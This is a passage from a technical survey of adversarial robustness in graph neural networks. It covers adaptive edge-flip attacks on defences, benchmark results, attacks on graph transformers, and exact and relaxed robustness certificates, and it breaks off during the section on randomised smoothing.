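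These comparisons are between upper bounds on robust accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the GCN's bound is probably the tighter one, because many researchers have spent years designing attacks for GCNs. If so, a defence's apparent lead over the GCN is probably too large. But EvA later lowered the GCN's bounds too, so a defence that seemed worse than the GCN may not be. Proving that it is worse would require a certificate that the GCN's robust accuracy exceeds the defence's accuracy under attack.

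### Why SVD-GCN looked robust

SVD-GCN computes a low-rank approximation of the adjacency matrix that keeps the r strongest patterns of connection (here r = 50) and discards the rest. Its designers noticed that Nettack's edges mostly affected the weaker patterns, so discarding those patterns should remove the damage.

SVD-GCN's low-rank approximation does remove much of the damage from attacks designed without accounting for it. In Geisler and colleagues' test from the previous section, SVD-GCN stayed more accurate than the ordinary GCN under edge flips chosen to attack the ordinary GCN. Nettack also works poorly against SVD-GCN, because it uses up its budget on edges that the approximation then discards.

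A gradient attack applied directly to SVD-GCN can still fail, even when many damaging graphs exist, because the gradient it follows can be unreliable. The derivative of the approximation involves dividing by differences between the strengths of the patterns. When a pattern just inside the cut-off is almost as strong as one just outside it, a tiny change to one edge can alter which of them is kept, and the gradient becomes huge and erratic.

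Researchers call this problem obfuscated gradients. The gradients are missing, unstable or misleading, so an attack fails for reasons unrelated to robustness. The problem was already familiar from image classifiers. Mujkanovic and colleagues recount that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had broken seven of the nine image defences they studied, and that all seven depended on obfuscated gradients.

Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided the unstable derivative by approximating the effect of the flips. If δA holds the changes to the adjacency matrix and LRA is the low-rank approximation, they use

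$$\text{LRA}(A+\delta A) \approx \text{LRA}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac12\,(P_{ii}+P_{jj}), \qquad P=\sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top$$

where ∘ multiplies matrices entry by entry and v₁ to v_r are the eigenvectors that describe the strongest patterns. The weight W_ij estimates how much of a change to the edge i–j survives. The attacker calculates W once from the clean graph, so the gradient no longer passes through the unstable step.

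A small graph shows the effect of the weights. It consists of a hub linked to four nodes that have no other links, and two separate pairs of linked nodes. With r = 2, the approximation keeps the hub's links and removes the link within each pair.

| New edge | Estimated weight | What the approximation actually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two pairs | 0 | 0 |
| From a neighbour of the hub to a pair | 0.125 | 0.5 |
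| From the hub to a pair | 0.5 | 1.17 |

An attacker who joined the two pairs would waste a flip. The weights underestimate how much of the other two edges survives, but they rank all three correctly. On the real graphs, the successful attacks likewise connected nodes with very many neighbours. With this change, a 2% budget was enough to push SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML below 24%. The first working version took about three days to develop.

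GNNGuard removes an edge if the similarity between its two nodes is below 0.1. This cut-off can also remove the gradient for edges that an attacker might want to add. GNNGuard also divides by numbers that can be close to zero. When searching for attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues let the gradient through the cut-off and made the division more stable. Their attacks then found edges to add between very similar nodes, which pass the filter, and deleted more existing edges than attacks on an ordinary GCN did.

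The problem also occurs on large graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested a similarity filter on Ogbn-Arxiv, which has about 169,000 nodes. The filter gave some protection against a non-adaptive attack, but under an adaptive attack, the network with the filter did slightly worse than a GCN without it.

### Perturbed graphs as a unit test

Testing a defence on the perturbed graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues published is a quick way to refute a claim of robustness. The edge flips that worked against ProGNN are especially useful because they also did a lot of damage to other defences.

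Passing the tests in the collection is weak evidence of robustness because an attack designed for one model often does less damage to another. In 15 of 16 comparisons on Cora-ML, the most damaging attack on a model was the one designed for that model, so a new defence would probably be more vulnerable to an attack designed for it than to any graph in the collection. A model that had memorised the clean graph would pass every test. The collection also covers only Cora-ML and Citeseer, so a bank with a payment network would have to create its own perturbed graphs.

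### The same attacks with different targets and settings

Ngo and colleagues examined how the result also depends on the nodes under attack, the settings of the attacked network and the baseline for comparison. Their May 2026 benchmark covers six graphs and involved 453,461 experiments, each training one network. They used about 78% of these runs to select network settings and the other 98,960 to evaluate attacks. The total reflects how many combinations they covered and doesn't measure how hard any attack searched for damaging edges.

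Most results are based on 750 attack attempts, with five random splits of the data, three training runs per split and 50 target nodes per run. The table gives the share of initially correctly classified targets on Cora that a fixed network misclassified after a single edge flip. GIN adds up neighbours' representations, and PNA combines several ways of aggregating them. SGA and GOttack narrow the search to part of the graph or to selected candidate edges.

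| Attack | GCN | GIN | PNA | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L¹D-RND (simple baseline) | 13.2% | 20.1% | 33.2% | 6.3% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 23.5% | 26.1% | 6.7% |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 26.5% | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| PGD | 29.3% | 25.1% | 26.8% | 6.8% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 27.5% | 26.8% | 8.1% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 8.4% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 25.3% | 31.6% | 8.4% |

All the attacks except the baseline used a surrogate to select edge flips, either a GCN or a linear version of one. PR-BCD did best against the GCN, which matched its surrogate, but was among the weaker attacks on PNA. PNA appears less robust than the GCN once the baseline's result is included, but an evaluator who ran only PR-BCD would conclude the opposite.

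With a budget of one edge, an evaluator who has the network doesn't need these approximations. Each target in Cora has 2,707 possible edge flips that touch it, so checking all of them for 50 targets takes about 135,000 passes through the network. Mujkanovic and colleagues used a similar method, greedy brute force, which at each step tries every flip that touches the target or one of its neighbours. It was usually their most effective attack on single nodes. For a budget of one edge and a two-layer network, its result is almost exact.

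When Ngo and colleagues included the nodes with the most and the fewest neighbours among their targets, attack success rates fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points. The average fall was about 7 points on Cora and 15 on PubMed. The success rate of PR-BCD against a GCN on PubMed with three flips fell by 26 points.

In their breakdown by degree, the attack success rate on Cora, averaged over three attacks and four undefended networks, was 88% for nodes with one neighbour, 31% for nodes with ten and 6% for nodes with fourteen. An evaluator could therefore report almost any rate in this range by choosing different targets. They don't give the budget for these averages, so the figures show a trend but can't serve as bounds.

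Their objection to the usual 40 targets is therefore a fair criticism of averaging over hand-picked nodes, but adding harder targets doesn't make the other nodes more robust. The effect also depends on the budget, since it disappeared when Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget in proportion to the target's degree. The usual 40 targets and the benchmark's 50 aren't random samples, so their success rates don't estimate the rate for the whole test set.

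Many evaluations fix the attacked network's settings, such as its number of layers and learning rate. Ngo and colleagues instead chose the settings with the best accuracy on clean validation data, as someone deploying the network would. This changed attack success rates by 5.2 points on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 16.4 points to a rise of 19.1. The selected networks were generally more vulnerable on Cora and Citeseer but sometimes more robust on PubMed. A robustness bound from an attack therefore applies only to the trained network that was attacked, not to GCNs in general.

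**The baseline.** L¹D-RND is a deliberately simple attack that uses neither gradients nor a surrogate. For each flip, it decides at random whether to add or delete an edge:

1. To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not yet neighbours of the target, and links the target to the one with the most neighbours.
2. To delete an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours, scores each by the total size of the features around it, and cuts the link to the one with the highest score.

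The baseline took 0.17 seconds to attack 50 targets on Cora, while Nettack took 20 seconds and PR-BCD took 159. On graphs where linked nodes tended to share a class, such as citation networks, it was usually the weakest attack against undefended models. Against defended models on the same graphs, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings. Against GRAND, it came first in 26 of 30 evasion and poisoning settings.

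If a defence withstands an elaborate attack but not this baseline, the elaborate attack was a poor test of that defence. Ngo and colleagues suggest that some defences rely on perturbed edges being the kinds that optimised attacks select, and that the baseline's edges don't fit that pattern.

### Practical attackers and worst-case attackers

GNNGuard was the best defence in the benchmark on citation networks. A single flip succeeded against it only about 5% of the time, averaged over three graphs and seven attacks including the baseline. But it was also one of the seven defences that lost much of their reported advantage when Mujkanovic and colleagues designed attacks for them. The two results are compatible because the attackers had different knowledge.

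Because Ngo and colleagues simulate practical attackers, who don't know the defender's strategy, they leave out attacks designed around a defence's central mechanism. They include a version of PR-BCD that optimises its flips directly on the defended network, and report that it did only marginally better than the surrogate version. This doesn't show that knowing the defence is of little use, because if a filter hides the gradients, a standard gradient attack on the defended network may help very little until the attacker works around it.

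Mujkanovic and colleagues want the tightest upper bound on robustness, so they give the attacker full knowledge. They accept that non-adaptive attacks matter for security, since a real adversary is unlikely to know everything. But they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a defence, and argue that a model that withstands strong attacks is probably also less vulnerable to weaker ones.

A low attack success rate in the benchmark is useful to someone whose likely attackers resemble the simulated ones, though the rate may rise once they learn which defence is in use. It is weak evidence of worst-case robustness. On Chameleon, a graph of Wikipedia pages in which linked pages often belong to different classes, every attack on GNNGuard had a success rate of zero. The defence had deleted all the graph's edges, leaving the network no links to learn from. An attacker who knew how the defence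 filtered edges would look for new edges between nodes similar enough to pass the filter, and the benchmark did not test such an attack.

### Graph transformers and attacks that do not run

Standard gradient attacks don't run on some networks. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first adaptive attacks for graph transformers, in which each node can use information from every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. Learned weights, called attention, determine how much it uses from each one. Because attention alone ignores the edges, most graph transformers also use positional encodings, numbers that describe where a node sits in the graph.

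Many of these encodings accept only whole edges. Graphormer, one of the five networks in the study, looks up a learned vector z_d for a node with d neighbours, and a learned number b_s for two nodes s steps apart. It adds b_s to the raw attention score w_ij:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}\big(w_{ij} + b_{\text{spd}(i,j)}\big)$$

where spd(i, j) is the length of the shortest path and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. PGD and PR-BCD search with fractional edges, but the network has no entry for a node with 2.3 neighbours. Other encodings use eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, which can change abruptly when an edge changes, as in SVD-GCN.

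Foth and colleagues replace these parts with continuous versions during the search. A replacement has to give the same predictions as the original network on any graph with whole edges, vary continuously between such graphs, and not use much more time or memory. For Graphormer's degree vectors, they interpolate between the nearest whole numbers:

$$\tilde z_{2.3} = 0.7\,z_2 + 0.3\,z_3$$

To compute path lengths, the attack counts an edge of weight p as a step of length 1/p, so an unlikely edge is long. Suppose two nodes are four steps apart and the attack tries an edge between them. At weight 0.1, the edge has length 10, so the shortest path is still 4. At weight 0.4, its length is 2.5, so the attack uses a value halfway between b₂ and b₃. At weight 1, the distance is one step, as in the real network.

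Foth and colleagues tested both node and graph classification, keeping the model's parameters fixed and using the strongest of nine attacks at each budget. For node classification, they let the attacker flip edges in CLUSTER, a collection of artificial graphs with separate test graphs. For graph classification, they flipped edges in Reddit discussion threads and injected nodes into graphs of how news stories spread online. Graph transformers were extremely fragile in many of these tests, and in some cases more so than message-passing networks. On the news graphs, injecting nodes with a budget of 2% of the edges could halve accuracy.

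Training on graphs perturbed by the adaptive attacks made the transformers substantially more robust, and in some cases they learned to resist attacks much better than message-passing networks did. The transformers were therefore originally fragile partly because of ordinary training. Measuring that fragility and training against it both required attacks that worked on these networks.

### What a reported number has to state

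Readers can use a figure for accuracy under attack or attack success as a bound only if they know what it measures. Ngo and colleagues, for example, report most of what readers need to interpret PR-BCD's success rate of 32.1% against the GCN on Cora.

| Information | For the figure of 32.1% |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Fixed parameters, any wrong class, access to the data but not the model, test nodes present during training |
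| Budget | One edge flip per target |
| Attack effort | Gradient search on a surrogate GCN, about 159 seconds for 50 targets |
| Target selection | Correctly classified nodes chosen by degree, by margin and at random |
| Results per node | Averages over 750 attempts |

So at most 67.9% of these initially correct predictions are robust to one flip. The same bound holds for attackers with a larger budget or more knowledge, since they can make the same flips. It doesn't extend to the rest of Cora's papers, because most of the targets were not chosen at random. The bound may also be loose because, as listed in the entry for attack effort, the search did not use the attacked network's own gradients or try every flip.

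Results for each node would also let readers count the targets broken by at least one of the seven attacks. Averages don't show how many nodes the attacks had in common. If the attacks overlapped as much as possible, together they broke 32.1% of the targets, and the upper bound on robustness stays at 67.9%. But the seven success rates add up to 187%, so if the attacks overlapped little enough, they could have broken every target, and the upper bound would be zero.

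## Exact verification and relaxed bounds for edge changes

Unlike an attack, a certificate has to cover the whole admissible set, and sometimes simple arithmetic is enough. The earlier target has a score of −1, two neighbours with scores of +4, and 1,000 possible new neighbours with scores of −2. The classifier is correct when the average score is positive, which is equivalent to the sum being positive. The sum starts at 7. A deletion lowers it by 4 and an addition lowers it by 2, so one flip leaves it at 3 or more, and the classifier is correct on all 1,003 graphs within a budget of one. With two flips, the attacker can lower the sum by at most 8, to −1, by deleting the edges to both original neighbours, which makes the classifier wrong.

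Networks with several layers are harder to verify, because bounding each part of the computation separately can be too pessimistic. Suppose a margin is the sum of two nodes' values, both 3, and the attacker can flip one edge, which can lower either value to −1 but not both. Bounding each value separately gives −1 for each, so the bound on the margin is −2. The true worst case is −1 + 3 = 2, so the prediction is robust even though the bound fails to prove it.

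A relaxed method computes such a bound, m_low, which is never above the worst-case margin m*:

$$m_{\text{low}} \le m^*, \qquad m_{\text{low}} > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{robust}, \qquad m_{\text{low}} \le 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{unknown}$$

If it finishes in time, an exact method determines whether m* itself is positive and returns either a proof or a counterexample. No gap remains between the lower and upper bounds for any prediction it decides.

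### PageRank and the exact worst case under local budgets

Bojchevski and Günnemann published the first certificates for changes to a graph's edges. Their method works for models whose scores depend on the graph only through personalised PageRank. In their main example, a neural network first gives each node u a score H_uc for every class c, using only that node's own features. The final score of a node v is a weighted average of these scores over the whole graph. The weights come from a random walk that starts at v. At each step the walker follows a random outgoing edge with probability α, set to 0.85, and otherwise jumps back to v. The weight π_v(u) is the share of time the walker spends at u, and the margin between the correct class y and another class c is

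$$m_{y,c}(v) = \sum_u \pi_v(u)\,\big(H_{uy} - H_{uc}\big)$$

An edge flip changes only the weights, not H, so the attacker must steer the walker towards nodes that favour class c.

Bojchevski and Günnemann treat this as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices with random outcomes. Each node is a state, and the action there is a choice of which fragile edges to include. The walker collects a reward r_u = H_uc − H_uy whenever it visits u. A node with 20 fragile edges has over a million possible actions, but one action for every node together make up a policy, and a policy is simply a perturbed graph. An algorithm called policy iteration finds the best one:

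1. Start with any set of flips.
2. For each node i, compute the total reward x_i that a walker starting there expects to collect before it next jumps back. This means solving the linear equations x_i = r_i + α × (average of x_j over i's outgoing neighbours).
3. Score every fragile edge, where A is the clean adjacency matrix:

$$l_{ij} = (1-2A_{ij})\left(x_j - \frac{x_i - r_i}{\alpha}\right)$$

4. At each node, flip the edges with the largest positive scores, up to the local budget b_v. Return to step 2 until the set of flips stops changing.

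The fraction in step 3 is the average of x over i's current neighbours, so the attacker benefits from adding edges to nodes with a better x than that average and deleting edges to nodes with a worse one.

The same rule solves the averaging example on which the greedy attack failed. The attacker has two flips and wants a low average. At the clean average of 2.33, an addition scores 2.33 + 2 = 4.33 and a deletion scores 4 − 2.33 = 1.67, so the first round adds two neighbours and the average falls to 0.6. A deletion now scores 3.4 and an addition 2.6, so the second round replaces both additions with deletions and the average falls to −1. The third round makes the same choice, so the algorithm stops. Unlike the greedy attack, it can reconsider every flip in each round.

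Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that policy iteration finds the worst graph when the only limits are on the number of edge changes at each node. With 10,000 fragile edges, it took a few iterations and a few seconds. The worst graph for a given pair of classes is the same whichever node is the target, so one run per ordered pair, or 42 runs for seven classes, gives exact worst-case margins for every node. If a node's margin is negative, the runs also produce a perturbed graph that changes its prediction.

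In the tests, the local budget was max(d_v − 11 + s, 0) for a node of degree d_v. At s = 10, the attacker could change up to d_v − 1 edges at a node, while at s = 6 they could change none at nodes with five or fewer edges. Far more predictions were robust when the attacker could only delete edges than when they could also add them. Lowering α, which keeps the walker closer to its start, made more predictions robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Training on the worst-case margins at s = 10 raised the share of predictions certified against deletions at that budget by around 13%.

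### Why a global budget is hard

Under local budgets, a flip at one node doesn't use up another node's allowance, so the attacker can choose the best flips for each node separately. Under a global budget, the attacker must weigh flips at different nodes against each other. Bojchevski and Günnemann show that the problem then includes link building, which means choosing the k new links to a web page that raise its PageRank the most. Link building is NP-hard, and under standard assumptions no algorithm can get as close to the optimum as we choose in time polynomial in both the size of the graph and the required precision.

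Message-passing networks are hard to verify even for one node. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, prove this using subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of positive whole numbers add up to a target. Suppose a node has neighbours with features 3, 5, 9, 14 and −17, and a two-layer network predicts one class if the features sum to zero and another otherwise. The attacker may delete up to four of the five edges. Deleting 5 and 9 leaves 3 + 14 − 17 = 0 and changes the prediction. Finding such a deletion means finding numbers among 3, 5, 9 and 14 that add up to 17, so a fast exact verifier would also solve subset-sum quickly, and subset-sum is NP-complete.

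All the edges in this construction end at the same node, so the problem would be just as hard with a local budget of four. The PageRank certificate is fast because of the model's structure as well as the form of the budget.

### From a hard problem to a lower bound

To handle a global budget, Bojchevski and Günnemann rewrite the attacker's problem as a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums. They add an auxiliary node for each fragile edge, with a switch that turns the edge on or off. Local budgets fit this form, but counting flips across the whole graph requires products of variables, which make the problem difficult again.

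Their relaxation replaces the exact count with a weighted one. Let x_i now measure how often the walker visits node i (roughly its PageRank score), and let x̄_i be the most it could be under the local budgets. A flipped edge that leaves node i counts as

$$\frac{x_i}{\bar x_i} \le 1$$

instead of 1, and the total has to stay within the budget B. Every perturbed graph that respects the real budget also respects this looser one. The relaxed attacker can therefore do at least as much damage as the real attacker, and the resulting margin is a lower bound on the true worst case. If node i gets half as many visits as it possibly could, for example, two flips there cost the relaxed attacker only one unit of budget. A tight value of x̄_i keeps this discount small, so Bojchevski and Günnemann compute it by running policy iteration with a reward at node i alone.

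If the lower bound is positive, the prediction is certified as robust. If it is negative, one can apply the edge flips from the relaxed solution and check whether they are within the budget and change the prediction. If they fail either check, it is unknown whether the prediction is robust. This method needs a separate linear program for each target and each wrong class, and Bojchevski and Günnemann tested it on 150 random nodes instead of the whole test set.

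Certificates for other networks soon followed. In 2020, Zügner and Günnemann published one for GCNs that covers only deletions, and Jin and colleagues published one for graph classifiers that relaxes the non-linear function. Hojny, Zhang and colleagues describe both as part of the state of the art they set out to extend in *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (2024). A more recent relaxed method, in *Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (2024), encloses the network's possible values in geometric shapes called zonotopes.

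### Turning a network into constraints

Hojny and colleagues' verifier, SCIP-MPNN, and Liu and colleagues' verifier, GNNev, describe the attacker and the network together as a list of constraints. Each fragile edge from u to v gets a Boolean variable p_uv, which is 1 if the attacker flips the edge. The budgets limit the sum of these variables, over the whole graph and at each node:

$$\sum_{(u,v)\in F} p_{uv} \le \Delta, \qquad \sum_{u:(u,v)\in F} p_{uv} \le \delta_v$$

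The next constraints reproduce message passing. If h_u is the representation of node u, its contribution to node v is

$$a_{uv} = (1-p_{uv})\,h_u \;\text{ for an existing edge}, \qquad a_{uv} = p_{uv}\,h_u \;\text{ for an absent one}$$

For sum aggregation, the message is the total of these contributions. GNNev also handles the maximum and the mean, using an extra variable in the mean's case for the node's number of neighbours, which changes with the flips. Further constraints apply the trained weights and the non-linear ReLU function, max(y, 0). The last constraint requires an error, meaning that some wrong class scores at least as high as the predicted one.

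A general-purpose solver then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it finds them, the variables p_uv describe an admissible graph that changes the prediction. If it proves the constraints infeasible, that proof certifies that no such graph exists.

To avoid trying every combination of flips, the solver first lets the Boolean variables take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier, relaxed problem. If the relaxed problem has no solution, neither does the original. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable, splits the problem into one case where it is 0 and another where it is 1, and repeats the process in each. This method, called branch and bound, uses relaxations to get an exact answer. A good relaxation rules out whole branches early, each of which may contain billions of graphs.

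### Why tight bounds matter

The relaxation is tighter when the solver has tighter bounds in advance on each value the network computes. Suppose a node sums messages of at least 2 from each of five neighbours, and the attacker may delete two edges. A method that ignores the budget must allow for the loss of all five messages, so its lower bound on the sum is 0. A method that uses the budget can count on at least three messages remaining, which raises the bound to 6.

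ReLU shows why the solver needs such bounds. If its input y lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, SCIP-MPNN encodes its output h with a switch s:

$$h \ge 0,\quad h \ge y,\quad h \le y - \ell\,(1-s),\quad h \le u\,s,\quad s \in \{0,1\}$$

With s = 0 or s = 1, these constraints give exactly max(y, 0). When the solver relaxes s to a fraction, the constraints allow outputs that the network can't produce, and wider bounds allow larger errors. If ℓ is positive or u is negative, s has only one possible value and the solver has one fewer case to consider.

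Hojny and colleagues use a six-node graph, with a budget of three changes at one node, to illustrate their two ways of tightening the bounds. The last column below adds the largest output that the relaxed constraints allow at y = 0, where the true output is 0.

| Method | Bounds on the node's input | Largest relaxed output at y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the budget | −9 to 9 | 4.5 |
| Static: use the budget once, at the start | −4 to 9 | 2.8 |
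| Aggressive: update after each decision about an edge | −1 to 4 | 0.8 |

On ENZYMES, a dataset of 600 protein graphs, static tightening cut the average time per case from 606 to 231 seconds with the open-source solver SCIP. Across ENZYMES and MUTAG, it solved 266 more cases within two hours each. Aggressive tightening gave tighter bounds but was slightly slower on average, at 246 seconds on ENZYMES, because it adds constraints throughout the search. However, it helped on the robust molecules in MUTAG, which were among the hardest cases.

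GNNev saves work differently, by adding the network to the problem one layer at a time. It starts with the last layer and lets that layer's inputs take any values within their bounds. If none of those values can change the prediction, the prediction is robust and the solver doesn't need to process the rest of the network. Otherwise, GNNev adds the layer before. This can avoid much of the computation in node classification, because each earlier layer brings in more distant neighbours. Graph classification benefits less because every layer includes all the nodes.

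### RobLight's search over edges

Lu and colleagues' RobLight drops the general-purpose solver and branches directly on the edges. At first, every fragile edge is undecided. At each step, the program makes two quick checks:

- It runs the network on the graph that keeps all undecided edges as they were. If the prediction is wrong, it has found a counterexample.
- It computes bounds on the class scores over every way of settling the undecided edges. If the predicted class always stays ahead, no counterexample exists in this branch.

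If both checks are inconclusive, RobLight picks an undecided edge and considers two cases: the attacker flips it, using one unit of the budget, or leaves it unchanged. The full search is still exact, because every branch eventually runs out of budget or undecided edges.

In the worst case, this takes about 2^(|F|+1) steps for |F| fragile edges. In tests with sum aggregation on Cora, the exponent averaged about 0.29 times its worst-case value. At that rate, a case with 30 fragile edges would take around 500 steps instead of two billion, but a case with 100 would still take over 600 million.

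RobLight gets much of its speed from reusing earlier results when only one edge has changed and from deciding the edges closest to the target first. On the Cora cases that every version of the program could solve, these and other optimisations cut the average time from 5.1 to 0.002 seconds.

### Comparing the three verifiers

The largest networks in the table are those in each verifier's own paper. A channel is one number in a node's representation.

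| | SCIP-MPNN | GNNev | RobLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Sum | Sum, maximum, mean | Sum, maximum, mean |
| Edge changes for node classification | Deletions | Deletions and additions | Deletions and additions |
| Edge changes for graph classification | Deletions and additions | Deletions and additions | Deletions and additions |
| Wrong classes checked | One | All | One or all |
| Feature changes | Not in the software | Yes | No |
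| Largest networks tested | 2 layers of 32 channels for nodes, 3 layers of 16 for graphs | 3 layers of 32 channels | 4 layers, 32 channels for nodes and 16 for graphs |

(Liu and colleagues state that SCIP-MPNN doesn't implement additions, but both Hojny and colleagues and Lu and colleagues ran it with additions on graph classification.)

Liu and colleagues compared GNNev with SCIP-MPNN on three-layer networks, with only edge deletions allowed and a limit of five minutes per case. On Cora, with a budget of ten, GNNev solved all 2,708 cases in an average of 8.1 seconds, while SCIP-MPNN solved 2,706 in an average of 13.9 seconds. On ENZYMES, with a budget of five, GNNev solved only 152 of the 600 graphs and SCIP-MPNN only 35.

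Lu and colleagues ran the tools on four-layer networks. The table gives the number of cases solved and their average time. For Cora, the attacker could delete up to 1, 2, 5 or 10 edges, and each case had a five-minute limit. For the two graph datasets, the attacker could add or delete up to five edges, under six combinations of global and local budgets, and each case had a ten-minute limit.

| Test | Cases | SCIP-MPNN | GNNev | RobLight |
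|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, sum, one wrong class | 10,832 | 8,912 (53.6 s) | 7,509 (27.1 s) | 10,812 (0.36 s) |
| Cora, sum, all wrong classes | 10,832 | – | 8,122 (23.3 s) | 10,826 (0.22 s) |
| Cora, maximum, all wrong classes | 10,832 | – | 7,092 (93.6 s) | 10,813 (0.36 s) |
| Cora, mean, all wrong classes | 10,832 | – | 7,473 (24.0 s) | 10,832 (0.11 s) |
| MUTAG, sum | 1,128 | 478 (128.7 s) | – | 1,128 (0.14 s) |
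| ENZYMES, sum, one wrong class | 3,600 | 672 (114.0 s) | – | 3,385 (15.9 s) |

RobLight's lead is probably larger than the difference in average times, since the averages leave out the hard cases that the other tools failed to finish. In Lu and colleagues' tests, SCIP-MPNN solved more of the Cora cases than GNNev, the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result. Possible reasons include the extra layer and the choice of solver, since Liu and colleagues ran SCIP-MPNN with the commercial solver Gurobi and Lu and colleagues ran it with SCIP.

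In the 2026 revision of their paper, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight is faster than GNNev. But they point out that methods based on mixed-integer programming can in principle record their proofs for a separate program to check, which RobLight can't do.

That advantage matters because exact solvers can also return wrong answers. Hojny and colleagues excluded 291 of 1,880 cases on MUTAG and 85 of 6,000 on ENZYMES because their solvers gave contradictory results. According to Lu and colleagues, the Gurobi version of SCIP-MPNN can wrongly report that no damaging graph exists, which would produce a false certificate.

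### How many predictions have a proof

RobLight reports certified shares for Cora with almost no undecided cases. The table covers all 2,708 papers and every wrong class, for an attacker who can only delete edges.

| Aggregation | 1 deletion | 2 deletions | 5 deletions | 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 78.5% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 53.6% |
| Maximum | 80.5% | 68.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Mean | 80.2% | 67.1% | 53.9% | 52.6% |

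RobLight decided every case with up to five deletions, so these shares are exact. With sum aggregation, deleting one well-chosen edge changes the prediction for 21.5% of the papers. With up to ten deletions, six papers remained undecided for the sum network and 19 for the maximum network, so the true shares could be as high as 53.8% and 56.8%.

The shares barely fall between five and ten deletions, probably because most papers have few edges nearby to delete. Lu and colleagues treat the edges as directed, with an average of two incoming edges per paper. A paper with no incoming edges is automatically robust because no deletion can affect it.

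These figures are certified ratios, not certified accuracy, and they include papers from the training set.

SCIP-MPNN's counts need more caution because it checks each prediction against only one wrong class, the next one in the dataset's numbering. For the sum network on Cora, 2,514 predictions couldn't change to that class after one edge was deleted, but only 2,126 were robust against all six wrong classes. The other 388, or 14% of the papers in Cora, would pass SCIP-MPNN's test even though an attacker could change their predicted class by deleting one edge.

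Graph classifiers did much worse when the attacker could also add edges. In Lu and colleagues' tests on MUTAG, only 58 of 1,128 combinations of molecule and budget were robust with sum aggregation, and RobLight found a counterexample for each of the others. Deletions alone can be almost as damaging. Liu and colleagues' three-layer network kept its prediction under every single deletion for only six of the 188 molecules. Liu and colleagues note that many of these counterexamples are chemically impossible, but they still prove instability under the stated threat model.

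### What limits exact proofs

Exact verification is still practical only for small networks. In 2025, Lu and colleagues knew of no published exact results for networks with more than four layers or 32 channels per layer. They report that RobLight could handle larger networks on graph classification, but they had nothing to compare it with because the other tools timed out on every example.

Evaluators also often choose manageable cases. In experiments on networks of Amazon and Yelp users and reviews, Liu and colleagues selected 1,000 nodes from each dataset, all correctly classified and with at most 200 nodes in their three-hop neighbourhood. The results therefore don't measure what share of either whole network can be certified, and they exclude the well-connected accounts that would be hardest to verify.

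Additions are harder to verify than deletions because a new edge can come from anywhere, while a deletion-only test involves only the existing edges within a few steps of the target. When Liu and colleagues tested additions on node classification, they made one randomly chosen absent edge fragile for each node. On Cora, this covers 2,708 of about 7.3 million possible additions, or 0.04%. GNNev solved all the Cora cases within five minutes each, but an attacker who could choose freely would almost always pick an edge that the certificates don't cover. Even with so few fragile edges, 152 Citeseer papers remained undecided for maximum aggregation at a budget of ten.

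A budget can narrow the admissible set as much as the choice of fragile edges. In the ENZYMES tests described above, Hojny and colleagues let the attacker change up to two edges at a node with the highest degree in its graph, one edge at a node with one neighbour fewer, and none at any other node. An undirected edge counts at both ends, so the attacker could add or delete it only if both of its nodes were of the first two kinds. About 60% of the cases were robust. Lu and colleagues' tests on the same dataset also checked one wrong class but allowed changes at any node, and 17% of the cases that RobLight solved were robust. The networks and global budgets also differed, so the limits on individual nodes may not explain the whole gap.

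## Certificates from randomised smoothing and from voting

Certificates from randomised smoothing and from voting treat the network as a black box. The defender runs the network on many altered copies of the graph, takes a vote over the predictions and calculates how far an attacker could shift that vote. This works for networks of any size or design, whereas exact verifiers track every step inside a network, which limits them to small networks. However, the guarantee applies to the vote rather than to the network's own prediction on the original graph.

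### Random flips with two probabilities

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted randomised smoothing to graphs. A random process φ deletes each existing edge with probability p₋ and adds each absent one with probability p₊, independently of all the others. If f is the original network (the base classifier), the smoothed classifier g predicts the class that f chooses most often on these random copies:

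$$g(G) = \arg\max_{y}\; \Pr\big[f(\phi(G)) = y\big]$$

Earlier methods for binary data used the same flip probability for ones and zeros. This doesn't suit graphs, because almost all pairs of nodes have no edge. On Cora-ML, flipping every pair with 1% probability would give each paper about 28 random neighbours, compared with about six real ones. With separate probabilities, the defender can delete 40% of the edges while adding only 0.1% of the absent ones, or about three random neighbours per paper.

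### The least robust classifier with the same vote

Let p be the share of random copies of the clean graph on which f predicts the correct class y. The defender wants to know how low this share could fall on a perturbed graph G̃. Since the method doesn't look inside f, it has to consider every classifier h that would have produced the same share on the clean graph:

$$\rho = \min_{h}\; \Pr\big[h(\phi(\tilde G)) = y\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr\big[h(\phi(G)) = y\big] = p$$

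If ρ is above one half for every graph in the admissible set, the correct class always keeps its majority.

Suppose p₋ = 0.4, p₊ = 0.001, and the attacker may delete one particular edge. The original and attacked graphs differ only in that edge, so their random copies fall into two groups, those with the edge and those without it.

| Random copy | Probability, clean graph | Probability after the deletion |
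|---|---|---|
| Contains the edge | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Lacks the edge | 0.4 | 0.999 |

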